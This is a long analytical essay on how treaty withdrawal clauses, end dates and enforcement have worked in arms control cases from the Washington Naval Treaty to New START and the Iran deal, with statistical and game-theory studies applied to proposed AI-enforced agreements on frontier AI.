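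In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV. Russia announced its own suspension the same day, so both governments had stopped observing the treaty when the notice period had barely begun. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a type the treaty had banned.

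America's NATO allies supported its finding that Russia had violated the treaty, although several European governments had hoped to save it. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but in August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

An AI enforcer could not have stayed neutral in this dispute. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so no shared body had measured the missile's range, and the United States kept much of its evidence secret to protect its intelligence sources. If the enforcer had released the United States based on its accusation alone, any member could escape its obligations by making an accusation. If it had waited for proof, it would have held the United States to a ban that Russia was probably violating. This is an argument for letting all members of an AI agreement see the monitoring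 data, and for continuing the monitoring as long as the restrictions last.

### The landmine ban

The 1997 landmine ban treaty prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Article 20 lets a state withdraw on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons, which need not be extraordinary events. As under the nuclear ban treaty, a state still at war when its notice expires remains bound.

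On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly since they joined. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too. Russia, which borders all five, has never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

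Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026, respectively. All five governments promised to keep observing the laws of war, which limit how armies may use mines.

The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross appealed to the departing states to reconsider, but no one imposed sanctions. Norway, which also borders Russia, criticised Finland's decision and said it would remain in the treaty. The ban remained in force with 161 member states, down from 166.

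Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because its war with Russia would have kept any withdrawal from taking effect. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention. Several other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. The rule against wartime withdrawal failed in the situation it was designed for, because nothing physically prevented Ukraine from using mines. An AI enforcer might have applied the rule as written, leaving Ukraine to defend itself without weapons that its invader was using.

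The five governments that left within two months were all reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and four of them announced the decision together. This order of events suggests that the treaty was not unravelling. Estonian mines pose no threat to Finland, so Estonia's departure gave Finland no new military reason to leave. Leaving as a group probably made the decision politically easier for each government, but that is a weaker form of contagion than the fear of falling behind a former partner.

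### Why some treaties survive an exit

The two missile treaties ended as soon as one side left, while the NPT and the landmine ban continued. Part of the reason is the number of members. In a two-party treaty, each side accepts limits in exchange for the other's restraint, so when one leaves, the other no longer gets anything for its own. In a treaty with 160 members, most lose little when one leaves. North Korea's bomb did not give Brazil or Sweden a reason to build one. South Korea and Japan had more cause for alarm, but American military protection gave them an alternative to building their own nuclear weapons.

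However, a treaty with several parties can still depend on one of them staying. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of five powers, and, as Finke notes, its terms allowed a single member's notice to end the whole agreement two years later. A treaty can also stay in force on paper after losing the state whose restraint was the main reason the others joined. An agreement to limit frontier AI signed by China and every NATO member would have more than thirty parties, but if either China or the United States left, the other would gain little from staying. The agreement would therefore behave much like a two-party treaty.

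Several of these exits were partly a response to countries outside the treaties. The Bush administration cited "rogue states" that the ABM Treaty did not cover, Trump complained about China's missiles, and the five European governments were worried about a neighbour that had never accepted the landmine ban. Finke expects the same problem with AI, and would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier systems. Stricter enforcement against members would not have removed any of these grievances, and might have made them worse by holding members to limits their rivals could ignore.

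The four treaties compared here differ in much more than their number of members. Two of them restrained Washington and Moscow, each of which could threaten the other's survival, and both treaties ended. The other two continued after smaller states left. It is therefore hard to tell whether a treaty's survival depended on the size of its membership or the importance of the departing state. The comparison does not include a superpower leaving a large arms control treaty that it had been observing, which would separate the two explanations.

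### The Baruch Plan

In all these cases, the departing state had accepted a treaty that allowed withdrawal. The nearest precedent for an agreement that did not is the Baruch Plan of 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented it on 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could contribute to a weapon, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries would agree in advance on penalties for certain acts, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission and seizing one of the authority's plants. A government that took back the plants on its own territory would therefore be committing a punishable offence. The permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto on other matters, but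 Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposed treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go forward without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

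Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union refused because it could not have blocked punishment. The United States could usually count on a majority in the commission and the Security Council, so without a veto the Soviet government would have depended on its rivals' judgement. Late in 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that inspectors could do their daily work free of any veto, but he did not give up the veto over the Security Council's response to a violation. This suggests that the veto over punishment mattered to him separately from inspection.

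There are at least three other explanations. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to stop it on any terms. The sequence was also unfavourable to the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory and halt its programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. And foreign ownership of mines and factories would have exposed a closed society and a planned economy to outsiders, regardless of the penalties.

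Stalin's existing programme and the American head start seem sufficient to explain the refusal. The best test of whether the punishment clause mattered would be a similar offer without it, but the United States never formally made one. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended an international authority without automatic penalties. Instead, the authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would know long before it could build a stock of bombs. Baruch added the penalties against the advice of Acheson, who thought they would only ensure a Soviet refusal. No one can say whether the Soviet Union would have accepted the milder version, but it would probably have failed too, because it kept the international ownership and the American head start.

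Punishment under the plan would also have worked differently from AI enforcement. The Security Council would still have had to vote, and members would have had to send their own forces, so punishing a great power would have meant a world war. A locked chip could restrain a great power without anyone having to fight. That makes the threat more credible, which could give a state more reason to refuse the agreement. But the Soviet Union would have been submitting to a majority of hostile governments. A system that applied fixed rules every party had helped write and could inspect might be easier to accept, as long as the weaker side did not believe the rules would keep it permanently behind.

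## What happened when agreements reached their end date

The Baruch Plan would have bound its members with no end date. Governments unwilling to accept that can agree to a fixed term and decide later whether to continue. Four arms control agreements had end dates of some kind: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the NPT, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. They differed in what would happen if nobody acted in time.

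### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships, and Japan was allowed 60% as much as the United States or Britain. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

Article XXIII of the *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. The treaty would end on that date if a member gave notice at least two years beforehand. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a member gave notice. One member's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year to discuss what came next.

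On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, less than thirteen years after signing it and two days before the deadline for ending it at the earliest possible date. *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934) confirmed that the American government had received the notice that day and that the limits would hold until the end of 1936. Secondary accounts disagree about the dates. Finke, for instance, places Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period.

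Japan objected to the ratio. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all of them had refused. He also promised that Japan did not intend to enlarge its navy. When the powers met in London in December 1935, Japan demanded equality with the two largest fleets. The Americans and British refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute mostly blames Japan's admirals, but adds that American and British leaders no longer thought the limits essential to their security.

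Japan and the United States both used the remaining time to prepare. In 1934 and 1935 Japanese designers drew up 24 designs for a battleship of 49,000 to 68,000 tons, according to Navypedia, an enthusiasts' reference site, and by October 1935 they had settled on nine guns of about 18 inches. Two weeks before the treaty ended, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936) relayed British intelligence that Japan was already testing guns of that size. Japan started building the ship, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. President Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships over eight years, which would bring the American fleet up to its treaty limits.

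The treaty restricted only the ships that members built or acquired, so designing a forbidden battleship broke no rule. A cap on AI training runs could leave a similar gap. In the last years before expiry, developers could design larger models, collect data and build data centres, then start training the day after the cap ended. Finke warns of this and suggests that the parties might have to extend the restrictions to preparation, which would make them harder to enforce. He adds that a known end date lets companies and other interested groups concentrate their lobbying around it.

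The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited cruisers and other smaller warships, had the opposite default. Most of it would end on 31 December 1936 unless every party agreed otherwise, with a conference in 1935 to write a replacement, according to a copy of its text at the National Library of New Zealand. Both treaties ended on that day, even though the other treaty would have continued if nobody had objected. The default made little difference once a great power had decided to leave. The London treaty's rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships survived because they had no end date.

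### How the NPT became permanent

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT to be permanent. Italy, West Germany and some other countries without nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them forever, so the negotiators settled on a first term of 25 years from the treaty's entry into force in 1970. Under Article X(2), quoted in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), a conference would then decide whether the treaty should continue "indefinitely" or for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority of the members could make that decision for all of them, but they could not choose to end the treaty immediately.

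The 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the non-nuclear members some bargaining power over the treaty's five nuclear powers, which had each promised, by joining, to negotiate towards disarmament. In a recorded interview with Onderco, Rauf recalls that Canadian officials saw the conference as "unique leverage" for winning concessions.

The United States made some of its concessions in advance. UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023), which includes an account by the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, describes the US decision to stop nuclear tests and negotiate a worldwide ban as crucial. During the ban negotiations, the United States also dropped its demand for a special right to withdraw after ten years. But Dhanapala calls the overall approach a "lowest cost strategy", in which the nuclear powers campaigned hard for votes and changed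 little else.

The conference received three proposals. Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely had 111 sponsors, more than the 90 votes needed from the 178 members. Mexico's combined indefinite extension with a number of disarmament measures. Indonesia and thirteen other countries proposed successive 25-year extensions, with a conference at the end of each. Dhanapala feared that a public split would weaken the treaty, so he negotiated a package that the conference adopted without a vote on 11 May 1995.

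In return for permanence, the non-nuclear states received several promises, which Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, set out:

- a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996
- negotiations on a treaty to stop producing material for bombs
- "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals
- further steps to protect non-nuclear members from nuclear attack
- more thorough reviews of how the treaty was working
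- support for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction

The extension was legally binding, but the promises made in exchange were only politically binding, as Dhanapala acknowledges. The decision contained no condition, although Iran's delegate called the extension "conditional". Malaysia's delegate objected to a permanent extension because a 25-year rollover would have given members a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear powers' performance, and thought a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria's delegate warned that permanence removed the urgency from disarmament talks.

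The record since then partly supports them. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no Middle East zone. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than half, though mainly through decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the 2026 review conference failed to adopt a document that would have reaffirmed the 1995 decisions.

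A renewal vote every 25 years might not have achieved much more. Most non-nuclear members rely on the NPT to keep their neighbours from building bombs, so a threat to let it lapse would have been hard to believe. They did give up a scheduled occasion when the nuclear powers needed their consent. They kept the right to withdraw individually under Article X(1), and Dhanapala warned that disappointed members might use it, but withdrawing is far more drastic than voting for a shorter extension.

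States without advanced AI could face a similar choice. They might accept permanent limits on their chips in return for a share of the technology's benefits. They would be repeating the 1995 bargain, with even fewer ways to reopen it, if an AI enforced the limits but the sharing depended on the leading states' goodwill. They could instead ask for periodic renewal, or for the AI to enforce the sharing as well as the limits.

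### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It came into force on 5 February 2011 for a ten-year term, which the parties could extend once by up to five years.

In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use New START's approaching end date as leverage. It first wanted China to join the talks, then asked Russia to freeze its entire stock of warheads in return for an extension of less than five years. The two sides could not agree on terms, and Russia had good reason to wait because Joe Biden had promised during his campaign to extend the treaty. After Biden took office in January 2021, the United States and Russia extended it for the full five years without conditions, two days before it would have expired.

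Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

New START's single extension had been used, so keeping its limits legally binding beyond 2026 would have required a new agreement. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not reply before the deadline. In January 2026 he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires", according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic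 Nuclear Arms*. Russia announced on 4 February that neither side was bound any longer, and the treaty expired the next day.

Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that on 17 February a senior American official denied that the two governments had an informal understanding to keep observing the old limits.

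When the treaty expired, its monitoring rules ended along with its limits. Even if both governments had wanted to stay below 1,550 warheads, neither would have had a right to check on the other. An AI agreement could avoid this by keeping monitoring in force after the restrictions end, so that states could see whether their rivals were starting a race.

### The Iran deal and its staggered end dates

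In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and lifted the UN's sanctions. The restrictions ended in stages, with each end date counted from either October 2015, when the parties adopted the deal, or January 2016, when they put it into effect.

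| Restriction | Duration |
|---|---|
| UN limits on arms sales to and from Iran | 5 years |
| UN limits on Iran's missile programme | 8 years, or less if inspectors concluded that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| The Security Council's power to restore the old sanctions | 10 years |
| Uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
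| Monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore processing | 25 years |
| Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons | No end date |

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, monitoring would have outlasted the limits on Iran's nuclear program, unlike in New START. But the negotiators had aimed for a breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, of at least a year. President Obama conceded in 2015 that it might shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years, as Iran installed better centrifuges. When Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, he called the end dates unacceptable. In that sense the sunsets helped to end the agreement years before most of them arrived, though Iran would probably not have signed without them.

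### How snapback worked

Snapback was a procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran broke the nuclear deal. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore them. Resolution 2231 instead required the Security Council to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

1. A participant that believed another was breaking the deal took its complaint to a joint commission. The commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board had about five weeks to settle it, unless the participants agreed to take longer.
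2. If they failed, the complaining state could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". It did not have to prove its claim to a court or obtain the Council's approval.
3. The notice started a 30-day countdown. If no Council member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
4. The resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. If it failed, or if the Council did nothing, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force at the end of the thirtieth day.

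Under snapback, a single permanent member of the UN Security Council could start the process of restoring sanctions and then veto any attempt to stop it. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto over punishment, whereas snapback kept the veto and let a permanent member use it against the accused state.

In August 2020, the United States tried to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. It had left the nuclear deal in 2018 but argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members rejected this, successive Council presidents took no action, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. An AI enforcer would also have needed a way to determine whether the United States was still a participant. If the parties had given each participant a cryptographic key for triggering sanctions and forgotten to cancel the American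 one, the system would have accepted the US notice despite the Council members' objections.

Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim to use snapback because they had never left the deal. From 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another in response to the American exit, and by mid-2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The three governments had opened a formal complaint in January 2020 but held back from snapback for more than five years, partly because it would end the deal. Their right to use it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. On 28 August they gave notice that they were invoking it, and offered to postpone the October deadline by up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

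They did not reach an agreement. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China maintain that the restoration of UN sanctions was void. They argue that the Europeans never completed the dispute procedure and had themselves broken the nuclear deal by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. They say a state that disregards its own obligations cannot enforce those of others. The Europeans reply that they had tried for years to resolve their complaint and that Iran's violations were plain. The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans on procedure, because the countdown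 depended on a participant's notice and the resolution did not require the Council to check whether they had completed the dispute procedure. The objection that the Europeans were in breach is harder to dismiss, because the resolution did not say whether a participant in breach could still give notice.

Only the countdown to restoring sanctions was automatic under snapback. People first had to decide that Iran was in breach, and governments had to apply the sanctions afterwards. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, and in October 2025 they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. UN members are therefore following two incompatible accounts of the law. An AI enforcer would have made the sanctions harder for dissenting states to ignore, and so more effective. But it would also make a wrongful notice of breach far more damaging, so drafters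 would need to include a quick way to challenge the notice before the countdown ended.

The end date also affected when the Europeans acted. If they had waited until November, they would have lost the power to restore the sanctions, so they used it while negotiations were still possible. Members of an agreement could face the same pressure if their AI enforcer's authority were about to expire.

### Choosing the default

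New START suggests that an agreement that lapses by default can end without either side openly choosing to end it. Both presidents had spoken well of keeping the limits for another year, but the limits lapsed after an offer to keep them went unanswered. If the treaty had continued until somebody gave notice, one government would have had to take responsibility for ending it. That might not have saved the treaty, given Russia's suspension and American worries about China's growing arsenal. Japan took that responsibility in 1934, even though it had hoped to share it with others.

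If an agreement will continue regardless, parties that are content with it have little reason to renegotiate, a problem the non-nuclear members of the NPT have faced since 1995. An agreement that lapses unless renewed gives the dissatisfied side more bargaining power, but only if that side can credibly threaten to let it end. Game theorists add that a known end date can weaken cooperation well before it arrives.

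The choice of default would matter more with an AI enforcer. When an ordinary treaty lapses because of a missed deadline, governments can keep observing it while they negotiate. If locked chips unlocked on a set date, some states might within hours start training runs the agreement had forbidden, and the others could not count on them to accept the locks again. If the chips stayed locked until all parties agreed to release them, any one state could block the release.

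The Washington treaty's rule avoids both problems. The limits continue by default, any party can end them with long notice, and all parties must meet before the limits expire. In an AI agreement, the notice period would have to be longer than the time a rival needs to prepare in secret, or the restrictions would have to cover those preparations.

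## Statistical studies of exit clauses and withdrawals

Researchers have tried to measure how often states leave agreements and what usually follows, which famous exits such as Japan's and North Korea's can't show. Their data cover thousands of agreements on subjects from whaling to foreign investment, but few of these agreements resemble a treaty on AI.

### How often states leave

Between 1945 and 2004, states gave notice of leaving multilateral treaties 1,547 times, according to records kept mainly by the United Nations. They ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, about 21 times for every exit. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member this way. The number of exits grew over the decades, but exits did not become more common relative to ratifications, which also grew.

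Many of the 1,547 exits had little political importance. Governments sometimes leave obsolete treaties, and some conventions require a state to leave the old version when it ratifies a new one. The count omits threats to leave and notices that states later took back.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses a narrower definition, counting only cases where one state leaves a multilateral treaty and the others remain bound. States did this 572 times between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. The two counts also cover different sets of treaties, so neither gives a general exit rate, but exits are uncommon in both.

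*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) has the longest data series on withdrawals from international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched mainly news reports and found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when they were losing power. A declining state has reason to press its demands before its bargaining position gets worse.

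The series ends before the American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026, so it can't show whether those years departed from the earlier pattern. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of these are formal intergovernmental organisations, and that the country belongs to about 90 such organisations. Most of the rest are forums, funds and parts of the UN, which would not be included in their series.

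### What exit terms states agree to

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos avoided a bias towards famous treaties by drawing a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. She argues that drafters allow more flexibility when they expect shocks. *The Continent of International Law* (2016) treats details such as notice periods as safeguards that stop states from using this flexibility to disrupt cooperation. But the sample includes few treaties on each subject, so it reveals little about why treaties on the same subject have different exit terms.

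In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau studied 86 agreements and found that notice periods were longer where members had more reason to cheat. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement and places that at the 28th percentile of their sample, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

Environmental treaties fit this pattern badly. Each country is tempted to let others bear the cost of cutting pollution, which should make long notice periods common. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) examined 619 such treaties and found that only about 2% require more than twelve months' notice. Another 34% require exactly twelve months, just over a quarter require less, and 36% specify no notice period.

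Exit clauses are more common in organisations that can outvote a member. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, compared the founding charters of 264 organisations:

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

The pattern held when they controlled for subject and for differences in members' power, although missing data reduced that comparison to 171 organisations. They argue that weak states want an exit clause as insurance against rules they cannot block. By that reasoning, states that expect to be outvoted would insist more on an exit clause if a large fraction of members could change the locked chips' rules than if every member had to sign.

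### Why a simple comparison misleads

Drafters include exit clauses where they expect trouble, and the trouble itself affects how many states join and leave. A simple comparison of treaties with and without exit clauses therefore can't show how much of any difference is due to the clause.

Treaties with exit clauses can lose members more often than treaties without them even if the clauses have no effect, because drafters may include them more often in treaties on volatile subjects. Suppose 5% of 100 treaties on calm subjects lose a member, as do 20% of 100 treaties on volatile subjects. Drafters put exit clauses in 20 of the calm treaties and 80 of the volatile ones, and the clauses don't change anyone's behaviour. Of the 100 treaties with a clause, 17 will lose a member (1 calm and 16 volatile), compared with 8 of the 100 without one (4 of each).

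Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, found this kind of choice in 2,536 investment treaties, most of which protect companies from one country that invest in another. Some let either side leave at any time, while others bind both for at least five years and sometimes for decades. The strictest allow exit only during a set window and renew automatically if a government misses it. Democracies whose companies invested abroad obtained longer commitments from less democratic partners, whose promises they had more reason to doubt. If treaties with strict terms later broke down more often, the cause might be the unreliable partner rather than the strict terms.

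Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure the drafters' concerns. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes the form and substance of agreements as "intimately linked", which makes it hard to isolate one clause from the rest of the agreement. The data also exclude every treaty that failed because negotiators could not agree on exit terms, and those failures would be the best evidence of whether states refuse agreements they cannot leave.

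An exit clause can matter even if no one uses it. Daßler and colleagues note that powerful members may treat weaker ones better because the weaker ones could leave, and as a result no member needs to leave.

### Whether exit clauses attract members

Peacock and colleagues modelled which environmental treaties each state signed between 2004 and 2014, controlling for a treaty's subject, its popularity and how much it demanded. The odds that a state would sign were more than ten times as high for treaties requiring over twelve months' notice of withdrawal as for those requiring exactly twelve. For treaties with shorter notice, the odds were about a sixth of those for twelve months. A possible explanation is that governments value protection from other members' sudden departure more than a quick exit for themselves.

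This result is fragile. Only about a dozen treaties had the longer notice, and in data for 1994 to 2004 longer notice was associated with fewer signatures, not more. The study is also better evidence about the length of notice than about the right to leave. Treaties with no notice period attracted somewhat fewer signatures than those with twelve months' notice, but states may still have been able to withdraw from some of them under the general law of treaties.

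Two of the study's control variables matter at least as much for AI enforcement. The odds of a state signing were about 85% lower if a treaty allowed members to punish violations with sanctions or by revoking the treaty. The odds doubled with each step up a four-point scale of flexibility within the treaty, which covered reservations, exceptions and later changes to the rules. Drafters who want strict enforcement may therefore be able to attract some reluctant states with escape clauses and amendments, as well as a right to leave. The selection problem applies here too, since drafters may reserve sanctions for treaties with more demanding obligations, which the study measured only roughly.

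### What leaving costs and achieves

Schmidt measured how other states treated a country after it left a treaty. He examined 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, and compared the treaty's remaining members with states that had never joined, before and after the exit. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state, while non-members showed no similar change. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

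The comparison is valid only if members and non-members would otherwise have followed the same trend. They might not have, because a state often leaves after a long quarrel with the members, which could have reduced cooperation anyway. Even taken at face value, 7.9% is a modest penalty and would be unlikely to deter a government that expected a decisive military or economic advantage from leaving an AI agreement.

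According to Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave international organisations, and withdrawal is mainly a bargaining tactic. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. It won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the notice period ended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that exit alone seldom produces fundamental reform, and that about half of the states that leave an organisation later return.

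### Whether one exit leads to others

Most withdrawals involve one state with a particular complaint, and no one follows, but when a powerful state leaves, others may leave too. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries, including France, Belgium and New Zealand, had left by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this a "virtual domino effect", but they warn that states may leave at about the same time because they share a grievance. For example, several whaling countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission after it changed its catch limits, and some did, without needing another country's example. An exit that damages the departing state can also discourage others from leaving.

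In another study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined whether organisations survive these departures. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 stopped operating without a successor. They estimated whether an organisation was more likely to die in the year after a member announced its withdrawal, allowing for differences such as size, region and purpose. They found no significant link for withdrawals in general, but the risk rose about fivefold when a founding member left. Organisations seemed more likely to survive when the departing member was economically powerful.

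The evidence for all three findings is thin. Only about ten of the deaths (7%) came at any point after a withdrawal. For withdrawals in general, the margin of error runs from a 60% fall in the risk of death to a sixfold rise, so the effect could still be large. For withdrawals by founding members, it runs from a 1.4-fold increase to an almost twentyfold one.

The result for powerful members is weaker still. The estimate is so extreme that practically no organisations must have died in the year after such a withdrawal. But fewer than 1% of organisations die in any year, so about one death at most would be expected after the 100 withdrawals in this group, even if they had no effect. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported that the departure of several members raised the risk of death. The published version, which used a different period, did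 not find this.

The study also left out two organisations that had five or fewer members when they ended and had recently lost some. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that members left after Iran's revolution in 1979. Leaving them out was reasonable, since an organisation must have at least three members to be in the dataset, so a withdrawal from a very small one can end it by definition. But an AI agreement that depended on two or three leading powers would resemble these cases more than the hundreds that remained. The finding that organisations usually survive a withdrawal therefore gives little reason to expect that such an agreement would.

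### How far the results apply to strong enforcement

In all of these data, a state that wanted to escape its obligations was physically able to. Strong enforcement meant that other governments could impose sanctions or a court could rule against the offender. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) observes that even treaties with severe enforcement problems, such as the NPT, often contain no formal punishment. The statistics therefore include few strongly enforced security treaties.

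Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. On the related question of authority, one study finds more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority and another finds no relationship. Even if the enforcement finding is right, it may not hold for an AI enforcer. A government that dislikes an ordinary treaty can quietly break it, so the number of formal exits understates how many states want to be free of their obligations. If an enforcer made cheating impossible, more of those states would have to ask to leave.

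The high rate at which states return may not apply to AI agreements either. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and neither absence gave it a capability that other members feared. A state that left an AI agreement and trained a forbidden model would still have the model if it later rejoined.

States' reluctance to sign treaties with sanctions probably extends to AI-enforced agreements, because governments decide whether to sign before any enforcement begins. They would have more to fear from a system that could physically stop them than from sanctions that other governments might never impose. The environmental data can't show how much more reluctant they would be, since the treaties studied involved much lower stakes.

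## Models of whether an agreement survives when members may leave

Statistical studies can't easily separate the effects of an exit clause from the effects of the problems that made its drafters want one. In a formal model, a theorist can change the exit rule and hold everything else fixed. But these models represent states very simply, and their results often depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

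### Patience, enforcement and the right to leave

Most of these models start from the *prisoner's dilemma*. Each of two states does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Suppose two countries have agreed to limit the size of their AI models, and each year brings them these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
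| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, both race and get 1. If they play every year, each can threaten to hold back only until the other races, and then to race forever. Cheating then brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. The choice depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now. Cooperation can last if

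δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the payoff from racing alone, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual racing. Here the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half. A government that values next year less than half as much as this year will cheat. The threshold rises with the prize. If racing alone were worth 101 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.98, and a state that expected a decisive victory might not fear retaliation at all.

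An enforcer can sustain cooperation even among governments that care nothing about the future. In *The economics of international agreements* (1995), the economist Scott Barrett shows that a binding penalty can make cooperation each side's best choice whatever the other does. With the payoffs above, any certain penalty greater than 2 would be enough. But Barrett argues that no third party can impose such a penalty on countries. An AI enforcer would be an attempt to create such a third party, and locked chips would go further by making racing impossible.

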